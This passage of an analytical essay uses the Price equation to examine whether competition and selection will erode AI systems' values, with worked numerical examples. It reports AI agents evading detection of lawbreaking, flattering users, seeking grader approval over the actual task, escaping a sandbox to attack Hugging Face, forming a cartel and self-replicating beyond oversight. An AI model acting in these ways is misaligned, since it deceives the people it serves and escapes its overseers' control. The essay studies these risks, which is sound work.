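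Hendrycks compares two agents, one told "don't break the law" and the other told "don't get caught breaking the law". The second can do everything the first can, and can also commit crimes that would go unnoticed, so Hendrycks expects it to do better and spread. This is right only if the crimes earn more than they cost. A client who buys the second agent takes on the risk of lawsuits and may have to watch it more closely than the first.

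Hendrycks uses "selfish" unusually, to mean behaviour that helps an AI's own information spread, often at the expense of others and with or without intent. An AI can count as selfish if it automates somebody's job or is so charming that people object to its removal. With a definition this broad, it almost automatically follows that selfish AIs will spread. The alarming conclusion also requires that harming people is usually more advantageous than serving them, which the three conditions for natural selection don't establish.

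### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, found a way to separate selection from every other cause of change. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes the equation in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

For a value that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and the average z̄ is the share of agents that have the value. An agent's relative fitness w is its growth compared with the average. Δz is the difference in z between an agent and its successors.

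The first term, the covariance of w and z, is selection. It is negative when agents with the value grow more slowly than the rest. The second term, transmission, is the average change between agents and their successors, weighted toward faster-growing agents. It includes changes from retraining.

The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict whether AI systems will lose their values. But anyone who uses it to explain such a prediction has to say which term will cause the loss.

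Suppose a market starts with 100 careful agents and 100 careless ones. The careful agents check their work, and the cost of the checks keeps their number level while the careless ones grow by 5% a quarter. After one quarter there are 100 careful agents and 105 careless ones. The average agent's line grew by 2.5%, so w is 1 ÷ 1.025, or 0.976, for the careful agents and 1.024 for the others. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z:

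0.5 × 0.976 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.012

The share of careful agents falls from 50% to 48.8%, entirely because of selection. If nothing else changes, the ratio of careful to careless agents halves in about 14 quarters, or three and a half years.

For a given percentage-point gap in growth rates, careless agents gain share more slowly in a booming market. If careful agents grow by 50% a quarter and careless ones by 55%, the ratio of careful to careless agents takes about 21 quarters to halve.

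### Retraining and subsidies

Retraining can cancel the loss. In the first quarter of the example, a developer would have to make 2.5 of the 105 careless agents careful, or about one in 42. Retraining the same fraction every quarter keeps the careful share at 50%.

A smaller effort still keeps some agents careful. If developers convert 1% of careless agents each quarter, the careful share settles at 21%. At 2% it settles at 42%, and above about 4.8% the careful agents take over, even though selection works against them throughout. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a similar balance in biology, in which selection improves traits while errors in transmission degrade them. The roles are reversed in this example, where selection reduces the careful share and transmission raises it.

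An owner can also pay to add careful agents. Matching the growth of the careless agents takes five extra agents in the first quarter. If each costs $1,000 to set up, the subsidy is $5,000 at first and about $10,000 by the fifteenth quarter, because there are more agents to match. An owner with a fixed budget eventually can't cover the subsidy, but one whose other income grows by 5% a quarter can.

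Bostrom suggests taxing the types of agent we don't value and subsidising the types we do. This is cheapest when the careful agents are rare. Suppose they make up a tenth of the market and aren't growing, while the rest grow at 5% a quarter. A tax that slows the rest by half a percentage point raises enough to speed up the careful agents by 4.5 points, so both groups then grow at 4.5% a quarter.

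But Bostrom warns that selection would reappear between countries, because a country with this tax would lose ground to one without it. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution permanently. A singleton is a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a moral code that enforces itself.

The example suggests that this conclusion is less urgent than it sounds. The taxed economy grows at 4.5% a quarter, and a country with only careless agents grows at 5%. The taxed economy would take 36 years to halve in size relative to the other, which leaves time to negotiate. Bostrom thinks the long run could arrive much sooner if minds can copy themselves quickly, and that governments might drop the policy early if they could see that they were losing. Both concerns would matter more if the tax were heavy.

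### How AI differs from biology

In genetics, steady change in one direction usually results from selection. Nettle (2020) explains in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that DNA-copying machinery works the same way whatever the DNA does. Copying errors therefore don't push a trait in any useful direction, and the transmission term is normally close to zero.

People change what they learn, so human culture can move in the opposite direction from the one selection favours. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five in the previous generation. In one version, singers of complicated songs had more prestige and attracted more pupils, so selection favoured complicated songs. But the pupils forgot the surprising parts and filled in something more obvious. This had a stronger effect than selection, so the songs became simpler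 in every generation.

AI systems acquire values more the way people learn to sing than the way they inherit DNA, because a developer chooses what the next model learns. The developer can add a value that makes the model less competitive or remove one that makes it more competitive. Hendrycks' more precise statement of the conditions for natural selection requires successors to keep a trait "without developmental bias", and deliberate retraining is such a bias. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so selection can still occur when one of them fails, but nobody can then assume that it decides the outcome.

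Hendrycks replies that competition largely determines developers' choices too. A company that trains its model to be more competitive selects for the same traits that natural selection would, so the distinction between natural and artificial selection isn't much use. This is the strongest part of the argument. It fits OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, which came from training on users' ratings. It fits the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra much less well, although OpenAI had commercial reasons for that too. Whether more decisions resemble the first or the second matters far more than whether AI technically meets the conditions for evolution.

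Copies of an AI model have the same parameters, so a value can't fade through copying errors as a gene might. Bostrom expected that advanced minds could prevent such errors almost entirely, but thought that new types would still arise through learning and the unexpected effects of combining modules. Today's agents change in comparable ways when operators give them new instructions, connect them to other software or train them further, as Cursor did with Kimi. Exact copying also preserves any agents in the original population that already lack the value.

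There are also few developers, and three of them hold most of the market for agents. Suppose one developer's model runs 40% of all agents, and half of all agents have a certain value, including all of that developer's. If an update removes the value from the model, the share of agents with it falls from 50% to 10% as soon as the update goes out. With the five-point gap in growth, selection would take about 11 years to produce the same fall.

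Such concentration makes AI's values depend heavily on a few companies' decisions, which is frightening if those decisions are bad. It also means regulators and customers have only a few companies to monitor. Selection has little effect when most agents are identical, because the covariance in the Price equation is zero when there is no variation.

### Selection among firms and products at once

Competition acts on several levels, and it can favor a value on one level while selecting against it on another. Suppose two companies have 100 agents each. Company A has 80 frank agents and 20 flattering ones, and company B has 20 frank and 80 flattering. Within each company, the number of flattering agents grows faster because they get better ratings. But clients trust company A more, so it grows faster overall.

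| | Start | Growth | One quarter later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, frank | 80 | 10% | 88 |
| Company A, flattering | 20 | 15% | 23 |
| Company B, frank | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Company B, flattering | 80 | 5% | 84 |
| Frank share, company A | 80% | | 79.3% |
| Frank share, company B | 20% | | 19.2% |
| Frank share, both companies | 50% | | 50.2% |

Frankness becomes rarer in both companies but more common in the market as a whole. Gardner explains that biologists use the Price equation to split selection in this way into a part between groups and a part within them. This is how a trait that harms individuals can spread because it helps their group.

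Company A's advantage in the example won't last by itself. Its agents become slightly more flattering each quarter, and eventually clients will have no reason to prefer the company. It has to keep retraining the agents to be frank, which it has a good reason to do if it knows why clients chose it.

### Selection inside training

A model can also acquire values through selection before it has any customers. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that a grader scores highly, and to show any other traits those answers share.

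*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that this process obeys the Price equation. The population is the model's possible answers, and an answer's fitness, w, is how much a training step changes its probability. A flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it, so for traits like this the transmission term is zero and all the change comes from selection.

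The first test of this used a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, so everything could be calculated exactly. Some answers had a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and rarer when it tended to occur in bad ones. A trait that no answer had could not spread.

Next, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. They varied how often the suggestions were correct, from 10% to 90% of the time, then measured how far a wrong suggestion could pull the model towards a wrong answer. The total change they predicted from the Price equation closely matched the change they measured.

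If suggestions are right 90% of the time and the model can solve only 60% of the problems, answers that follow the suggestion earn more reward than honest attempts, so deference could spread. Nobody wanted a deferential model, and no competitor was involved. Soubki and colleagues recommend checking traits that the reward doesn't target throughout training. A developer can do this long before its customers notice anything.

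A more worrying trait is reward-seeking, in which a model learns to pursue its grader's approval instead of the task itself. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

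The result may not hold for every model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to make a model a reward-seeker. It doesn't refute the original finding, because it was one person's course project and Olmo's training may have been shorter or less varied than o3's.

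Variety in training may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that training on more kinds of task makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This should make arguments like the one in *Physics of RL* easier to test.

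A simplified calculation shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds, and each round in which a strategy succeeds makes that strategy 1% stronger. At first, working out what the grader rewards is a thousandth as strong as a habit that suits one kind of task. If there is only one kind of task, both strategies succeed in every round, and the habit stays a thousand times stronger. If there are ten kinds, each with its own habit, each habit succeeds in only 100 rounds and grows 2.7-fold. Working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all 1,000 rounds and grows about 21,000-fold, which makes it nearly eight times as strong as any of the habits.

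Developers compete for customers who want agents that can do many kinds of work, so they train agents on many kinds of task. If the theory is right, this training could make agents more reward-seeking without anyone choosing that result. But developers can also change the graders or penalise reward-seeking, and they have commercial reasons to do so, because an agent that works to please a grader may do poor work when nobody is grading.

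### Cooperation and variety

Competition produced human kindness. People who cooperated did better than people who fought everyone, and many of our values, such as fairness and anger at cheats, help keep cooperation going. Some people therefore expect competing AI systems to develop similar values.

Cooperation can earn more than cheating when agents deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose two agents each earn $3 from an honest deal. An agent that cheats earns $5 once, but its partner then stops cooperating, so it earns only $1 from each later deal. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating, on average, if each deal has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. AI agents could meet this condition more easily than people, since they can keep perfect records and might be able to inspect one another's code.

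Other conditions are less certain to hold. The agents need roughly equal power, because one that can't be punished has no reason to behave well. They need lasting identities, but an operator can close an agent with a bad reputation and reopen it under a new name. Cooperation also has to create something worth sharing. Values like "never steal" exist partly because people can't work out the consequences of every theft. An agent that can calculate exactly when cheating would benefit it might cooperate most of the time without having anything we would call a value.

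Competition doesn't have to make everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform water, yet there are thousands of species, partly because a common species attracts enemies, which leaves openings for rare ones. Markets have similar openings. If a tenth of clients insist on careful agents and will pay for them, those agents' market share stops falling at about a tenth. Careful agents then survive, but this does little for people who deal with the other nine tenths.

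The biggest weakness of this reply is that AI systems could cooperate well with one another and still treat people badly. Hendrycks argues that capable AIs would have no reason, by default, to cooperate with humans. Values that survive because they are profitable will mostly protect those who can reward or punish the agents that hold them. An agent selected this way would be honest with a supplier it needs next week, but might not be honest with a pensioner who would never find out about a lie.

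### Competing now and spending later

An agent can care about something without spending money on it yet. Carl Shulman, who later helped write the race model, made this argument in a 2012 essay, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. An agent that wants a happy universe can expand as fast as a ruthless one and devote its resources to happiness once the race is over. Until then, the two behave the same way, so competition doesn't favor the values of either.

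Suppose two funds start at the same size and can each earn 10% a year. One spends a tenth of its return on good causes every year, so it grows by 9% a year and reaches 74 times its original size after 50 years. The other spends nothing and reaches 117 times its original size. It can then spend a third of its money on good causes and still have more than the first.

Bostrom considered a similar idea in 2004 and gave three reasons to doubt it. Ruthless agents might steal from the others or get governments to favour them. The patient agents' values might change before they start spending. And if many patient agents want the same good future, each may leave the others to pay for it.

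The argument also works only for values that can be acted on later. A company can postpone giving to charity, but it can't make up for deceiving a customer today by being honest decades later. Most of the costly behaviour of AI agents can't be postponed either. An agent that drops its checks until the competition ends has already lost the value its clients cared about. Shulman's reply therefore applies much more to Bostrom's fears about the distant future than to an operator's choices this year.

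### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that good values in AI systems might not be enough if competition also changes the institutions around them. Companies treat people reasonably well partly because they need workers and customers, and governments listen to people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, both have less reason to care what people want.

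This can happen without any AI seizing power. A ministry that replaces its staff with AI agents saves money, and a company that does the same can undercut its rivals. Each step looks sensible by itself. The steps reinforce one another, because companies that no longer depend on people can lobby for laws that suit them, and people with less income have less influence over governments and companies.

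This is a good answer to the hope that cooperation will save us, since cooperation usually includes those who have something to offer, but it is weaker as a forecast. Pensioners do little paid work, but they are among the best-protected groups in many rich democracies because they vote and own property. People could keep their votes and property after AI takes their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes and property depend on institutions that have so far needed people, and no country has yet tested what happens when those institutions no longer need them.

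### Agents that pay for themselves

Malthus's theory doesn't fit most agents today, because an operator owns them and decides how many to run. The closest match would be an agent that runs on an open-weight model, earns its own money, rents its own computing power and starts a copy of itself whenever it can afford one. The model's developer couldn't retrain it, and no owner would cover the losses if its values made it less profitable.

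Suppose each such agent earns $5 a day more than its computing costs, and starting a copy costs $100. A careless agent can pay for a copy every 20 days. A careful one spends $1 a day on checks, so it needs 25 days. If both types start with the same number of agents, careless agents outnumber careful ones by nearly 13 to 1 after a year.

As the copies crowd the market, their earnings fall towards the cost of computing. When the surplus falls to $1.50 a day, a careless agent copies itself every 67 days and a careful one every 200. Below $1, careful agents lose money and start to shut down, while careless ones keep multiplying. Selection gets stronger as margins get thinner, and in this case thin margins lead to the loss of a costly value.

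Agents that could take over other people's machines would make this competition worse, because they wouldn't have to cover the cost of computing and would undercut every agent that paid. The agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face weren't trying to earn money, but their escape shows that test environments don't always contain the agents inside them.

Earning money legitimately has been harder for AI agents. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. Newer models did better in a second trial, but people still had to stock the shelves, and a self-supporting agent would also have to pay for its own tokens. In Andon Labs' vending contest of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 showed enough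 business skill to organise a cartel, but the contest was a simulation with no real suppliers or customers.

Even a profitable agent needs businesses to rent it a server and accept its payments. Those businesses can ask who is responsible for it, and a government can require them to. Ordinary companies can run the same open-weight model and also have lawyers, bank accounts and a recognised brand, so an agent on its own would start at a disadvantage. Its best opportunities are probably in work where customers don't ask who they are dealing with, such as online advertising, cryptocurrency trading and fraud.
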